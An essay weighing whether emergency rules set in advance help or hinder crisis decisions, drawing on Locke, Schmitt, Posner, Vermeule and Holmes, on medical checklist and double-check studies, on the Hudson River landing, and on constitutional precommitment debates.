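# Do rules set in advance help or hinder decisions in a crisis?

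## The dispute and its terms

Most governments, hospitals, airlines and companies write down in advance at least part of what they will do in an emergency. Political theorists and lawyers have long disagreed about how tightly such rules should bind the people in charge. Some hold that a crisis calls for free judgment, because nobody can foresee its details and following procedure takes time. Others hold that people judge worst when frightened and hurried, so a government or company decides better if it must follow rules made in calmer conditions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, this became a bitter argument in the United States over detention, surveillance and war, and the positions scholars took then still shape the debate. Stock exchanges that halt trading in a crash and companies that build powerful AI systems now face the same question.

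### Rules, standards and discretion

A *rule* requires a particular action regardless of other considerations. A speed limit is a rule, so someone who drives at 70 in a 50 zone has broken it even if the road is empty. "Drive carefully" is a *standard*, which requires the driver to decide how to drive by weighing whatever matters at that moment. Rules are quick to apply and easy to check, but they lead to the wrong decision when a case differs from the ones their makers had in mind. Standards fit more cases but depend on the judgment of whoever applies them.

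*Discretion* is the freedom to decide case by case without a binding rule or an outside check. A parent has discretion when deciding whether a feverish child needs a doctor. A police officer who must later persuade a court that a search was reasonable lacks discretion in this sense, even though no rule dictated the search.

Rules also differ in what they govern. *In Case of Emergency*, by the legal theorist Stephen Holmes (2009), illustrates the difference with medical examples. "Always wash your hands before inserting a stent" is a *first-order rule*, which prescribes the act itself. "Get a second opinion before major surgery" is a *second-order rule*, which prescribes how to reach the decision but leaves the decision open. The distinction matters for crises because lawmakers can write a second-order rule without foreseeing the crisis. Even if they cannot list in advance the circumstances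 that justify holding someone without charge, they can, as Holmes points out, set the procedure that the government must follow before and after it does so.

The word "emergency" covers both *urgency*, meaning that there is little time to act, and *novelty*, meaning that nothing like this has happened before. A pan of burning oil is urgent but familiar, whereas the first parents who had to decide how much time a small child should spend with a smartphone faced a new problem and had months to think about it. Holmes accuses the defenders of discretion of confusing the two, and the charge has some force, since they have opposite implications for rules set in advance. Urgency rules out long consultation, which is a reason to settle the response beforehand. Such a response is less trustworthy when the situation is new, but new situations often leave time to consult. A threat that is both new and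 fast is difficult because it makes a prepared response less trustworthy and leaves little time to work out another.

Some rules come with an *override*, a provision that lets the responder depart from the rule when it plainly does not fit. For example, hospital software may block a drug dose above the usual maximum but release it once the doctor types in a reason. Overrides are hard to draft because one that is too easy to use lets responders ignore the rule at their discretion, while one that is too hard to use makes them follow a rule that everyone present can see is wrong.

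### The case for discretion

Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) gives the classic defence of *prerogative*, the ruler's power to do what the public good requires where no law applies, and "sometimes even against it". Locke argues that a legislature is not always sitting and has too many members to move quickly. Its members cannot foresee everything, and even a good law does harm if officials apply it rigidly in every case. For example, the law forbids pulling down an innocent person's house, but doing so may save the street when the house next door is on fire.

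Locke put limits on prerogative that his modern admirers sometimes leave out. Rulers may use it only for the public good, and the people may limit it by statute once rulers abuse it. He repeated the saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to liberty, because their successors claim as a right what the people had tolerated from someone they trusted. Locke wrote that where the ruler also controls when the legislature meets, there is "no judge on earth" of whether he has used the power well, and the people can only "appeal to heaven", which in practice means resistance. His theory therefore explains why rulers need discretion much better than it explains how anyone can correct them short of revolt.

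The German jurist Carl Schmitt, writing in the 1920s, drew a harsher conclusion from the same worry about foresight. According to Criddle (2010), in *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, Schmitt held that "the precise details of an emergency cannot be anticipated", and that the sovereign must therefore have unfettered power to decide both whether an extreme emergency exists and what to do about it. This was part of his larger view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, that no legal order could function without a sovereign authority, however much liberal constitutions tried to do without one. His premise about foresight is plausible, but it does not fully support his conclusion. If nobody can foresee the details of an emergency, first-order rules will often fail, but that does not mean a constitution cannot specify who declares the emergency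 or who reviews the declaration a month later.

Adrian Vermeule, an American law professor, makes a more troublesome argument in Schmitt's line, about what rules can achieve in practice. According to Criddle, Vermeule argues that American administrative law already contains "black holes", exceptions that free agencies from legal constraint in an emergency, and "grey holes", where judges stretch words such as "reasonableness" until only the appearance of review remains. He regards both as inevitable. If he is right, the benefits of binding rules matter less, because the rules will stop binding in the crises they are meant for.

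John Yoo defended presidential discretion on the grounds of speed and unity. Yoo was a lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the US Justice Department that gives the executive branch legal advice. Two weeks after the September 11 attacks, he signed the memorandum *The President's Constitutional Authority to Conduct Military Operations Against Terrorists* (2001). It argues that a single executive can evaluate threats, consider choices and mobilise resources with a "speed and energy" far superior to that of any other branch. It draws on Alexander Hamilton, one of the framers of the US Constitution, who had credited government by one man with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch". Yoo concluded that determinations about a terrorist threat, and about the amount, method and timing of the force used in response, were "for the President alone to make" and that no statute could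 limit them.

That argument starts from a claim about competence, that one person acts faster than many, and draws a legal conclusion, that Congress may not bind that person. The legal claim has since lost support. In *Status of Certain Opinions Issued in the Aftermath of the Terrorist Attacks* (2009), the Office of Legal Counsel, where Yoo had worked, said it no longer held certain propositions from several of its 2001–2003 opinions about how the President and Congress share authority over war and national security. The claim about competence could be true even if the legal claim is false, because a president who lacks the power to ignore Congress might still decide better if Congress stood aside.

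In *Online Symposium*, Eric Posner, also a law professor, and Vermeule (2007) defend roughly that view on the basis of its consequences. They call it the *deference thesis*, which holds that in an emergency, legislatures and courts should defer to the executive's policy judgments more than they do in normal times. They argue that people trade liberty against security all the time, in ordinary legislation as much as in war, so there is nothing scandalous about striking the balance differently when the danger grows. They also argue that in an emergency the executive is better placed than the other branches to strike that balance.

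Lawson (2007), in *Ordinary Powers in Extraordinary Times*, a sympathetic review of *Terror in the Balance*, sets out the book's reasons for thinking the executive better placed than judges in a crisis. A judge's mistake does more harm in a crisis. Wrongly insisting on a warrant may spoil a drug raid in peacetime, but in wartime it may let a plot against a city go ahead. Judges are generalists, and their insulation from politics also cuts them off from information about new threats. And since each emergency differs from the last, the precedents they normally rely on help little. The argument requires only that the executive be better placed than judges, not that it be wise, and Lawson could see no answer to its main point.

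Posner and Vermeule concentrate on three objections, all of which they reject. The *panic theory* is that frightened officials overreact, or exploit a frightened public, and only judges can stop them. According to the *ratchet theory*, restrictions adopted for a crisis do damage long after it ends. The *democratic failure theory* is that emergency measures are especially likely to be undemocratic. Posner and Vermeule answer the panic theory in particular by maintaining that government "does no worse during emergencies" than in normal times.

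They think the shift of power to the executive is permanent, at least until conditions change dramatically again, because terrorists can now reach the United States more easily and kill more people than before. Only ordinary elections, political competition and limited public scrutiny remain to restrain a president. This is uncomfortable for anyone who accepted the deference thesis assuming that emergencies end.

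### The liberal reply

Holmes replies that rules help governments act competently as well as protect liberty, because rules, deliberation and outside scrutiny catch mistakes that people under stress would otherwise make. His main argument is therefore that shedding rules does not improve safety, rather than that freedom is worth some loss of it. Rules that work this way are *enabling constraints*, limits that increase what a person or a government can achieve. The legal philosopher Martin Krygier, reviewing the article in Jotwell in 2011, compares the state to a swimmer whose technique turns thrashing into speed. Holmes's reply also draws on the theory of *precommitment*, which holds that people limit their own later choices because they expect to choose badly when the moment comes. He grants that some rules would impede a good response if officials followed them slavishly, but denies that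 this justifies throwing out rules wholesale.

The reply defends several different practices under one heading, and they need not succeed or fail together.

*Fixed rules for action*, such as those for hand-washing, take almost no time in a crisis because somebody has already done the thinking and the staff have rehearsed, but they suit only situations that recur. *Required deliberation* obliges the decision-maker to consult, hear objections or consider alternatives before acting. It handles new situations much better, but it takes hours or weeks, and it helps little if everyone consulted already agrees or is afraid to speak. *Checks by outsiders* give a court, a legislature or another independent body the power to demand reasons and, in the strongest form, to block the decision. These checks work only if the outsiders know enough to tell a good reason from a bad one, which Posner and Vermeule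 doubt.

Much of the dispute is about outside checks on the executive. A supporter of the deference thesis can endorse hospital checklists and army drills, and can want the president to consult widely, provided that the executive writes these rules and may drop them. Holmes means rules that the executive cannot revise or ignore at will. A hospital protocol that saves lives is therefore evidence for fixed rules in familiar emergencies, but by itself it is very weak evidence about whether a judge should review a detention.

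### Breaking the law in the open

Oren Gross, another legal scholar, rejects the choice between bending the law and being trapped by it. *Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003) starts from a question Abraham Lincoln put to Congress in 1861, whether the government should let all the laws but one go unexecuted to avoid violating that one. A state might apply its ordinary law unchanged, which Gross calls "business as usual", or it might accommodate the crisis by reading the constitution more loosely or passing special statutes. Gross worries that under accommodation, emergency powers outlast the emergency. Officials and the public get used to them, the powers grow, and courts keep citing the precedents.

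Gross proposes instead that in an extreme case officials may act outside the law, so long as they admit it openly and give their reasons. The public then deliberates and decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to ratify what they did. If it does not, the officials answer for an illegal act. An override is a permission inside the rule, whereas on Gross's model the act is still unlawful when the official commits it, so the rule stays intact for the next case. Officials are restrained by their uncertainty about whether the public will approve. The proposal is attractive, but it depends heavily on candour. It offers little protection against officials who act in secret or find a lawyer to certify that they broke no law, and a frightened public may ratify almost anything.

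### What would count as evidence

A little arithmetic shows where the sides differ. Suppose a check lowers the chance of a serious error by *p*, and that such an error would cost *L*. The delay costs *D*. There is also some chance, *q*, that the check blocks an action that ought to have gone ahead, at a cost of *B*. The check is worth having when

*p* × *L* > *D* + *q* × *B*.

Both sides agree that *L* is large in a crisis. Defenders of discretion add that *D* and *B* grow too, and that *p* shrinks when the threat is new because the checkers know little about it. Liberals reply that *p* grows, because hurried and frightened people make more errors for a check to catch. Both arguments are coherent, and theory alone cannot show which effect on *p* is larger.

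The best evidence would compare many similar decisions, some made with a given procedure and some without it. Such comparisons are possible in hospitals but mostly not in wars or constitutional crises. Even where there are enough cases to count, the reason for a pattern may be unclear. Democracies, for example, have certain advantages in war, but *War and Constitutional Design* cautions that this is no guide to how much discretion to give the executive unless constitutional choices affect the outcomes.

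Testing the dispute against a single crisis requires piecing together what happened and what would probably have happened otherwise. The, case supports the liberal reply if information that would have exposed the mistake existed at the time, the missing step would probably have brought it to light, and there was time to take that step. It supports discretion if a rule delayed or misdirected the response, people did better by departing from a rule, or outsiders blocked something that would have worked. If a check operated as designed but changed nothing because the outsiders went along, that also counts against the liberal reply, though it is hardly a reason to trust the executive.

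Outcomes alone are a poor guide to whether a decision was made well, because a patient can die after two careful opinions and a drunk driver usually gets home. If a procedure cuts the rate of serious error from ten in a hundred crises to four, four in a hundred will still go wrong with it and ninety would have gone right without it. Comparing one of those failures with one of those successes would make the procedure look harmful. Failures are also better recorded, since disasters get public inquiries, while a foiled plot may stay secret and a mistake prevented by a second opinion often leaves no trace. It is fairer to judge a decision by whether people made it in a sensible way, given what they knew or could have found out at the time.

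## The two-nurse blood check and what it shows about rules in emergencies

Holmes begins *In Case of Emergency* with his own daughter, who was in a coma after a serious fall and has since recovered. Two nurses hurried into her room to prepare a transfusion. One read the blood type aloud from the bag of blood, and the other read the patient's name and blood type from her medical chart. They then swapped bag and chart and read everything aloud again, so each had checked both.

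Blood of the wrong type can kill a patient, and so can delay. The nurses knew this and still took a few seconds to check the blood, because hospitals have learned that people in a hurry make basic mistakes. Holmes was struck that the people who best understood the danger were following a set procedure. In the American debate after 2001, by contrast, anyone who wanted the government to keep to its rules had to answer the charge of underestimating the danger.

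### The argument from the hospital

Holmes first argues that urgency favors rules, although defenders of discretion usually count it as their best point. A nurse with no time to think does better with a procedure worked out earlier. One emergency-room rule, for example, is to clear the windpipe before stopping the bleeding. Someone working by instinct may treat the bleeding first, because a bloody wound is easier to notice than a blocked windpipe. Holmes thinks people make this sort of mistake in emergencies generally. Under stress, they freeze, panic or fix on one threat and miss the next, and then they are slow to admit the error. He hopes this extends the argument from hospitals to terrorism, since the officials who respond to an attack will be frightened and rushed in familiar ways even if the attack is like nothing before it.

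Teams can also rehearse a rule. Each nurse knew what the other would do next, and a hospital can teach the same routine to new staff. Pilots and soldiers regularly practise using their judgment in simulators and war games, so Holmes goes too far in saying that nobody can practise discretion like this. Still, two people with excellent judgment may get in each other's way if neither can predict what the other will do.

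He also denies that rules crowd out improvisation. Nurses who do the blood check by habit can focus on whatever is unusual about the patient. He compares rules to grammar, which people must follow to say anything new and be understood.

All this concerns crises in which seconds count. For threats that last, Holmes turns to second-order rules, such as getting a second opinion before surgery. The risk that terrorists might get a nuclear weapon was a new kind of danger, but it would last for decades, which left time to consult, argue and change course. Speed and secrecy help a government carry out a policy, but Holmes doubts that they help it judge how serious an obscure threat is, because that takes people willing to say the first guess was wrong.

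The hospital example supports his argument less on this point, because the blood check is a first-order rule and he gives no figures for how often second opinions help.

Holmes ends with four reasons for governing counterterrorism by rules. Officials perform better when they have to give reasons for what they do. After a mass murder, the urge to retaliate in kind is almost impossible to resist without firm guidelines set in advance. Like-minded people who decide in isolation focus on one danger and overlook others, including those their own remedies create. And when outsiders can't see the threat, officials will be tempted to feign urgency, so a democracy should minimize what they can gain by it. Only the second reason, about guidelines, closely resembles the blood check. The other three are about having to face people who may disagree, and Holmes supports them mainly with the treatment of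 prisoners after 2001 and the decision to invade Iraq.

### Posner's reply

Krygier, in his Jotwell review, thought the hospital analogy was hard to resist. Posner (2013) argued against it at length in *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11*, because he saw that it threatened the case for deference. Critics of deference usually say that the risk of abuse outweighs the safety gained by giving the president wide discretion. If the analogy holds, that discretion brings no gain in safety, and the deference thesis fails even before the risk of abuse is considered.

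He answers that it gets the economics of rules backwards. The economics come largely from another legal scholar, Louis Kaplow, who pointed out in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to apply. It is worth a legislature's effort to work out a speed limit that millions of drivers will use, but not a rule for a situation that comes up once. Posner concludes that rules suit recurrent conduct and standards suit unusual conduct. A rule can also be too lax, since a speed limit of 60 allows a novice to drive at 60 at night on a crowded, dangerous road.

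Posner also thinks medical protocols are less firm than they look. Holmes had called hand-washing a rule without exceptions. Posner replies that if the tap water were contaminated or the emergency room ran out of soap, staff would treat the patient anyway, and someone would rightly sue them if they refused. He sees protocols as presumptions, which trained people may set aside when the facts behind them do not hold. He notes that when trade unions work to rule, employees follow every instruction literally and get very little done. Hospitals need doctors with years of training, in his view, because instructions are not enough.

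Posner then turns to 11 September. Police have a protocol for hostage-taking, which begins with clearing the area and making contact, but it covers only the early steps because every hostage-taker is different, and experienced officers have to judge when to use force. The attacks were much less like any earlier case. The government did not know how many more al-Qaeda members were in the country, what they planned or how much support they had. Posner calls protocols worthless in that position. Officials had to improvise under a vague standard, to protect the public and preserve civil liberties as far as possible. Congress could not hold hearings in the middle of this, and judges lacked the secret information they would have needed. Posner concedes in a footnote, though the point deserves more prominence, that the argument for deference would be weaker if al-Qaeda attacked again, because the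 government had learned so much about it since 2001.

In Posner's view, the first shock did not pass quickly enough for Congress and the president to wait it out before writing new rules together. Officials reasonably feared that other plots were under way, and the anthrax scare made worse weapons seem possible, so they had to write the rules while still under threat. They also had to write them in secret, because terrorists gain a great deal from knowing how a government watches and questions people. Doctors can publish a transfusion protocol because no patient gains by outwitting it. Outsiders may also misjudge a proposal, since a policy that looks sensible on public information may duplicate an existing secret programme. A closed group may talk itself into error, but Posner says that countries accept this risk in ordinary wars for the sake of secrecy.

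Posner's remaining objection is that nurses are *agents*, who carry out a protocol somebody else wrote, while the *principal*, the person in charge, has to be able to change it when it turns out to be wrong. He notes that the Bush administration liked protocols and had minutely detailed ones for interrogation, but it wrote them itself and did not apply them to itself. He doubts that lower-ranking officials can constrain the people in charge. In 2011 the head of the Office of Legal Counsel told President Obama that keeping American forces engaged in Libya would violate the War Powers Act, but Obama went ahead, relying partly on other officials who disagreed.

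### What the original article had already answered

Holmes anticipated several of these objections. He acknowledges that trauma specialists meet the same problems repeatedly and that terrorism is different. He replies that human weaknesses recur, but he calls this only "an initial answer", and it is incomplete. Knowing that people fixate on one danger is a reason to make them look again, but it does not supply a first-order rule for an attack nobody has seen before.

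Holmes and Posner are closer on presumptions than they seem. Holmes overstated his case about hand-washing, but elsewhere he describes a legal right as a presumption that the government can rebut with an adequate justification. Their disagreement is about who has to be convinced. Posner would let the responder decide that the presumption has failed, while Holmes wants the executive to persuade somebody else. Posner's own example is awkward for his view, because the doctor who clings to a protocol in the wrong case ends up before a judge who is not a surgeon, and medicine seems to function despite this. However, the court reviews the decision afterwards and can usually see the records.

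Holmes had also addressed judges' lack of expertise, which Posner and Vermeule had stressed in their earlier book. He argued that even if the executive alone does better than a court alone, it might not do better than an executive that has to explain itself to a court. The logic is sound, but it doesn't show how much having to explain would improve decisions.

Holmes has more to say about secrecy than the reply suggests. Secrecy hides mistakes from the people who could correct them, including those in other government departments, and a 1980 statute already lets American courts protect classified evidence without holding the whole trial in secret. Holmes adds that an enemy can exploit instinct as well as rules, as a matador does with a bull, so a commander who fears being baited has good reason to distrust the first impulse. But this does not fully answer the point about publication, because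 some methods stop working once the enemy has read about them.

Holmes is least convincing about the first weeks after the attacks. He prescribes fixed commands for urgent threats and consultation for new ones, but in the autumn of 2001 the threat was, for a time, both urgent and new. He treats the emergency as a long-term condition, which was fair by 2009 but much less obvious a month after the attacks. He also can't use the hospital example to show why the person who writes the rules should be bound by them. Nurses follow the protocol because the hospital trains and disciplines them. Congress, the courts or the voters would have to hold a president to the rules, and they might not. Still, while Posner is right that somebody must be able to revise a bad rule, that does not mean the president should be able to do it alone.

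### When a rule is worth having

The quarrel over recurrence is partly about quantities, and a simple model shows which ones matter. Let *q* now stand for the share of emergencies that are unfamiliar, in the sense that the people who wrote the rule did not have them in mind. In a familiar case, following the rule avoids an amount of harm *e* that unaided judgment would have let through. In an unfamiliar case, misapplying the rule does harm *m* that judgment would have avoided. Following the rule also costs *d* in delay every time. On average the rule does better than judgment when

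(1 − *q*)*e* > *qm* + *d*.

If we use the invented values *e* = 1, *m* = 5 and *d* = 0.1, one misapplied rule does five times as much harm as one well-applied rule prevents. The condition becomes 1 − *q* > 5*q* + 0.1, so the rule is better as long as *q* is below 15%. If one emergency in five is unfamiliar, responders should use their judgment, even though the rule would be right four times out of five.

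The inequality leaves out the cost of writing the rule, which Kaplow emphasised. That cost hardly matters when it is spread over thousands of transfusions. But a rule for something that happens once in a generation has to justify the whole cost in a single use, so it is worth writing only if *e* is very large, as it might be for a catastrophe.

An override lowers *m*, but it also allows some of the errors that the rule prevented. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that responders correctly override the rule in four out of five unfamiliar cases, which lowers the average harm in those cases from 5 to 1. Suppose that, because they are tired and rushed, they also override it by mistake in a tenth of the familiar cases, which lowers *e* to 0.9. The table gives the average gain per emergency compared with unaided judgment.

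| Share of unfamiliar cases | Strict rule | Rule with override |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.84 | +0.78 |
| 10% | +0.30 | +0.61 |
| 30% | −0.90 | +0.23 |
| 50% | −2.10 | −0.15 |

With these numbers, the strict rule is best when unfamiliar cases make up less than about 2.4% of the total. The rule with an override is best from there up to about 42%, and beyond that responders do better without the rule. The doubtful assumption is that people will recognise an unfamiliar case when they are in one, since somebody who has fixed on the wrong problem will probably also misjudge whether the rule fits.

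The blood check belongs near the top of the table. Reading the label twice is probably the wrong thing to do for very few patients, so a hospital gains little by letting nurses skip it. It makes more sense to estimate *q* for each task than for a crisis as a whole. Posner would put 11 September at the bottom of the table or off the end, but the response to the attacks consisted of many separate tasks, and some of them, such as evacuating a building or establishing who a prisoner is, were not new.

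A second-order rule, such as an obligation to get a second opinion, seldom forces anyone into a wrong action, so *m* is small and most of the harm comes from delay. That makes such rules attractive when a threat is new and there is time. But if the second person knows nothing useful, *e* is small too, and Posner thinks this is true of judges in matters of terrorism.

### Checklists in simulated crises

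Medical researchers have measured something close to *e*. Medical Xpress' *Checklists in operating rooms improve performance during crises* (2013) describes a trial in which 17 operating-room teams went through 106 simulated emergencies. The teams consisted of anaesthesia staff, nurses and surgical technologists, with somebody playing the surgeon. Each team used crisis checklists in a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest. The teams missed 23% of the life-saving steps from memory and 6% with checklists, and every team did better with checklists.

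Some of the lapses were basic. According to Relias Media's *Checklist improves crisis management*, teams without a checklist took more than a minute and a half to start chest compressions on a patient in ventricular fibrillation, a heart rhythm that stops the heart from pumping blood. Teams with a checklist completed all seven critical steps for malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to certain anaesthetics.

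The surgeon Atul Gawande, the trial's senior author, told Medical Xpress that surgeons had believed for decades that such crises were too complex for simple checklists. Defenders of discretion say much the same about national security, but in the operating room it was wrong. These crises are common in a large hospital, but an individual clinician may see one very rarely. The checklists could still help because the people who wrote them drew on the experience of the whole profession. So *q* depends on how much the writers of a rule have seen, which may be far more than its users have.

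The trial could not measure *m* because the researchers tested crises for which they had prepared checklists, so no team had to discover midway that no checklist fit. It also counted completed steps, which are only a proxy for patient survival.

Later research mostly has the same strengths and gaps. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, a 2023 plan for a study in a working emergency department, cites an experiment in a simulated surgical ward in which a checklist cut omitted critical steps from 33% to 10%. In a simulated intensive care unit, teams with checklists performed nine key items instead of seven. Researchers rely on simulation because real emergencies are rare and come without warning. By 2024 some had begun studying design. *A Comparative Analysis of the Impact of Two Different Cognitive Aid Bundle Designs* (van Haperen, Kemper and colleagues, 2024) compared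 two layouts of the same content. A paper from May 2026, *Impact of an augmented reality-based decision support system on teamwork*, cites better adherence to guidelines in simulated cardiac arrests of newborns, children and adults, but finds the effect on workload and teamwork less clear.

Holmes cites some evidence from real patients. After intensive care units in Michigan adopted a five-step checklist that included hand-washing and sterile gowns, bloodstream infections there fell by two thirds within three months. A federal research office then stopped the checklist's use over informed consent. Holmes treats this as a bad rule obstructing a good one, which is fair, but it was also an outside body blocking something that worked, as defenders of discretion fear.

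That checklist was for routine care. For emergencies, a January 2026 review, *Airway Management in the ICU and Emergency Department in Resource-Limited Settings*, cites audits in which brief airway checklists reduced complications such as low blood oxygen. It also recommends checking the time after 20 seconds of looking into the throat, so that nobody becomes absorbed in a failing attempt, and letting any team member, however junior, call for everyone to stop and give oxygen. A rule about who may call a halt is a second-order rule that can be used almost instantly, so Holmes may have been too quick to reserve such rules for threats that leave time to consult.

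Checklists also have drawbacks. *Do cognitive aids reduce error rates in resuscitation team performance?*, an Australian paper from 2020, points out that staff cannot find and digest a complicated protocol while a patient is dying. *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids* (2022) warns that clinicians may feel restricted and that picking the wrong checklist may affect the whole team. The second of these risks is the *m* that the 2013 trial left out. Clinicians also often do not use the checklists they have. In *Why are critical event checklists not always used in the perioperative setting?* (2025), Clebone, Klock and colleagues surveyed one hospital's anaesthesia department before and after it introduced crisis aids. They hypothesized that clinicians ignored such aids partly because they did not know how the aids could help.

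### Does a second nurse help?

The evidence for the kind of check Holmes watched is weaker, and most of it concerns medicines, not blood. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per thousand medicines when two nurses checked and 2.98 when one did. That is almost 30% fewer errors, but it took roughly 1,160 double checks to prevent each one, and the researchers who ran the comparison questioned whether so small an effect mattered clinically.

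*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that double-checking reduced the risk of omitted doses by 30%, but it also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one. Most studies in that review had not established whether the nurses were checking independently.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, an August 2026 survey of 89 Italian units, found that units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. Yet units with no second check did not differ clearly from those that double-checked every drug. It is hard to say what effect the checks had, because some units may have introduced them in response to a problem, and conscientious units may report more of their errors.

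One problem is that nurses often skip the check or do it badly. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review from April 2026, attributes this to interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low. It also distinguishes an independent check from a "primed" one, in which the second nurse already knows what answer to expect. The routine in Holmes's story looks at least partly primed, because the second nurse had just heard "Type A" when she looked at the chart, and both nurses had heard it twice by the time they swapped. Two checkers may also relax because each trusts the other to catch the mistake, and a legislature reviewing a president's work could easily do the same.

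The blood check may well be worth doing even if it prevents only a very rare error, because it takes seconds and a mismatched transfusion can kill. But the trials of crisis checklists, which mostly came after Holmes's article, support his argument better than his own example does.

### The landing on the Hudson

Three months before that article appeared, an airline crew faced an emergency that their checklist only partly fitted. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 struck a flock of geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines at less than 3,000 feet. According to the 2010 accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air accidents, the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, took the controls while the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, worked through the checklist for the loss of both engines.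 Its designers had assumed a failure above 20,000 feet, where a crew has time to try restarting the engines. The crew completed about a third of the checklist. Sullenberger landed the aircraft on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike, and all 155 people on board survived.

The crew followed their drill where it helped. They divided the work as they had practised and used the checklist that best fit the situation, a choice the investigators endorsed. But Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, before he called for the checklist. The investigators credited this with preserving electrical power and the automatic protections that keep the aircraft from stalling. He also used his own judgment in deciding to land on the river.

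Posner could fairly describe this as an expert setting a presumption aside, and Holmes could fairly call it improvisation on top of drilled routine. Nobody outside the cockpit could have reviewed the decision in time, so investigators reviewed it later using the flight recorders. In simulator tests, some pilots who turned back at once reached LaGuardia. The investigators discounted those results because a real crew needs time to grasp what has happened. When they tested a turn after a 35-second delay, the simulated aircraft crashed. They concluded that the river offered the best chance of survival, and they recommended that manufacturers write a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude.

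## Constitutions that set emergency rules in advance

About nine in ten national constitutions contain rules for emergencies, according to *State of Emergency*, by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt (2024). These rules specify who may declare an emergency, on what grounds, and which rights and procedures the government may then set aside. No employer can discipline a government as a hospital disciplines its nurses, so anyone who defends such rules has to explain why a country would want to restrict itself in advance and what would make its government comply.

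### Ulysses and the Sirens

In Homer's *Odyssey*, the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear it, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster made this the standard model of precommitment in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. A drinker who hands over the car keys on arriving at a party is also using precommitment.

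In *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis, 2009), the political philosopher János Kis identifies the features that make precommitment work in the story of Ulysses and the Sirens. Ulysses is thinking clearly when he orders his crew to tie him to the mast, and he knows that he won't be once the Sirens start singing. He regards his earlier wish as his real one. The crew don't have to use their own judgment, because he has told them exactly what to do.

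In the seventeenth century, Spinoza extended the example of Ulysses from one man to a whole country, in a passage that Elster (2000) quotes in *Ulysses Unbound*. Spinoza wrote that kings follow Ulysses when they tell their judges to apply the established law even against their own later commands. On this view, citizens use a constitution to forbid in calm times what they would be tempted to do in a panic.

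In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks how government by consent can be compatible with a constitution that an earlier generation deliberately made hard to change. He answers that a crowd cannot decide anything until it has settled who votes and how to count the votes. If people reopened those questions at every meeting, they would never reach the agenda. So even calm, rational people have a reason to make some rules hard to change, because they could not make decisions together without them.

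His example was Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French jurist who wanted the king's power to be absolute but advised kings to accept limits. A king who gives up the right to sell the crown's lands, for instance, becomes stronger because he keeps the income from them and depends less on his nobles for money.

*The Emergency Constitution* (2004), by the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman, gives a more modern example. Under Germany's constitution, a joint committee of both chambers acts for parliament if an attack prevents it from meeting. A country would be better able to defend itself after such an attack if it had already settled who could still pass laws.

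### Who is bound, and by what?

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied that Holmes was no longer talking about self-binding. As Kis reports the argument, settling a procedure leaves every outcome open. A people that adopts majority rule may still decide anything it likes, whereas Ulysses ruled out swimming to the island.

Waldron also doubted that a people can be compared to Ulysses, who was one man who briefly lost his judgment. Citizens regularly disagree in good faith, so when a later majority rejects what the founders wanted, there is no reason to assume that the founders were thinking more clearly. And while Ulysses's crew followed an exact order, judges who apply a phrase like "due process" have to decide what it requires.

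Kis answers that some procedures are more likely than others to produce good decisions. People who adopt a better procedure rule out some bad decisions in advance, even though they cannot list those decisions and do not expect to go mad. Waldron wants to keep elected parliaments, but Kis adds that Waldron's objections would count against them too, since representatives are few, use their own judgment and sometimes decide against what most citizens want.

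Waldron and Holmes disagree less about emergencies than they appear to. Waldron accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that legislatures sometimes panic, but he thinks that panics are short and that a delaying procedure could deal with them while leaving the last word to the majority. Such a procedure is a second-order rule, much like those Holmes recommends. Waldron's objections apply mainly to courts that strike down what a legislature still wants after it has calmed down.

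Elster himself came to doubt the comparison between a constitution and Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. He objected in *Ulysses Unbound* that constitution-makers often bind other people, as when a majority binds a minority or one generation binds the next. He also warned that a constitution may prove too rigid in a crisis, because rules that protect against one danger can prevent people from responding to another.

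One reply to the worry about binding others is to ask what they would have agreed to. A chapter in Bjørnskov and Voigt's book, which Voigt first published alone, applies this test to emergency rules. Voigt imagines citizens who know how governments have behaved in past emergencies, but not whether they will belong to a suspected minority in the next one. He thinks they would reject the usual arguments for wide powers. The need for speed, for example, is a weak reason because legislatures can also act quickly. Congress passed the Patriot Act, a counterterrorism law of more than 300 pages, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The citizens would also know that voters demand action after a disaster and that politicians like to supply it, whether or not it helps, so they would agree to rules that restrain this urge. Declaring an emergency would require the consent of several bodies and give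 the government few extra powers, and any special measures would end when the emergency did.

Voigt's argument is attractive, though the Patriot Act is an odd example for it. By passing 300 pages in 45 days, Congress showed that it can act fast, but it may also have shown the urge that Voigt wants to restrain. Nor can consent that is only imagined stop a president.

Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks what makes a government obey its constitution. Lawyers usually answer that courts do, but judges have no troops, which leaves unexplained why a popular president would obey them. James Madison, the chief designer of the US Constitution, wrote to Thomas Jefferson in 1788 that if a rebellion alarmed both the people and the government, and they wanted to suspend the right to challenge one's detention in court, "no written prohibitions on earth would prevent the measure".

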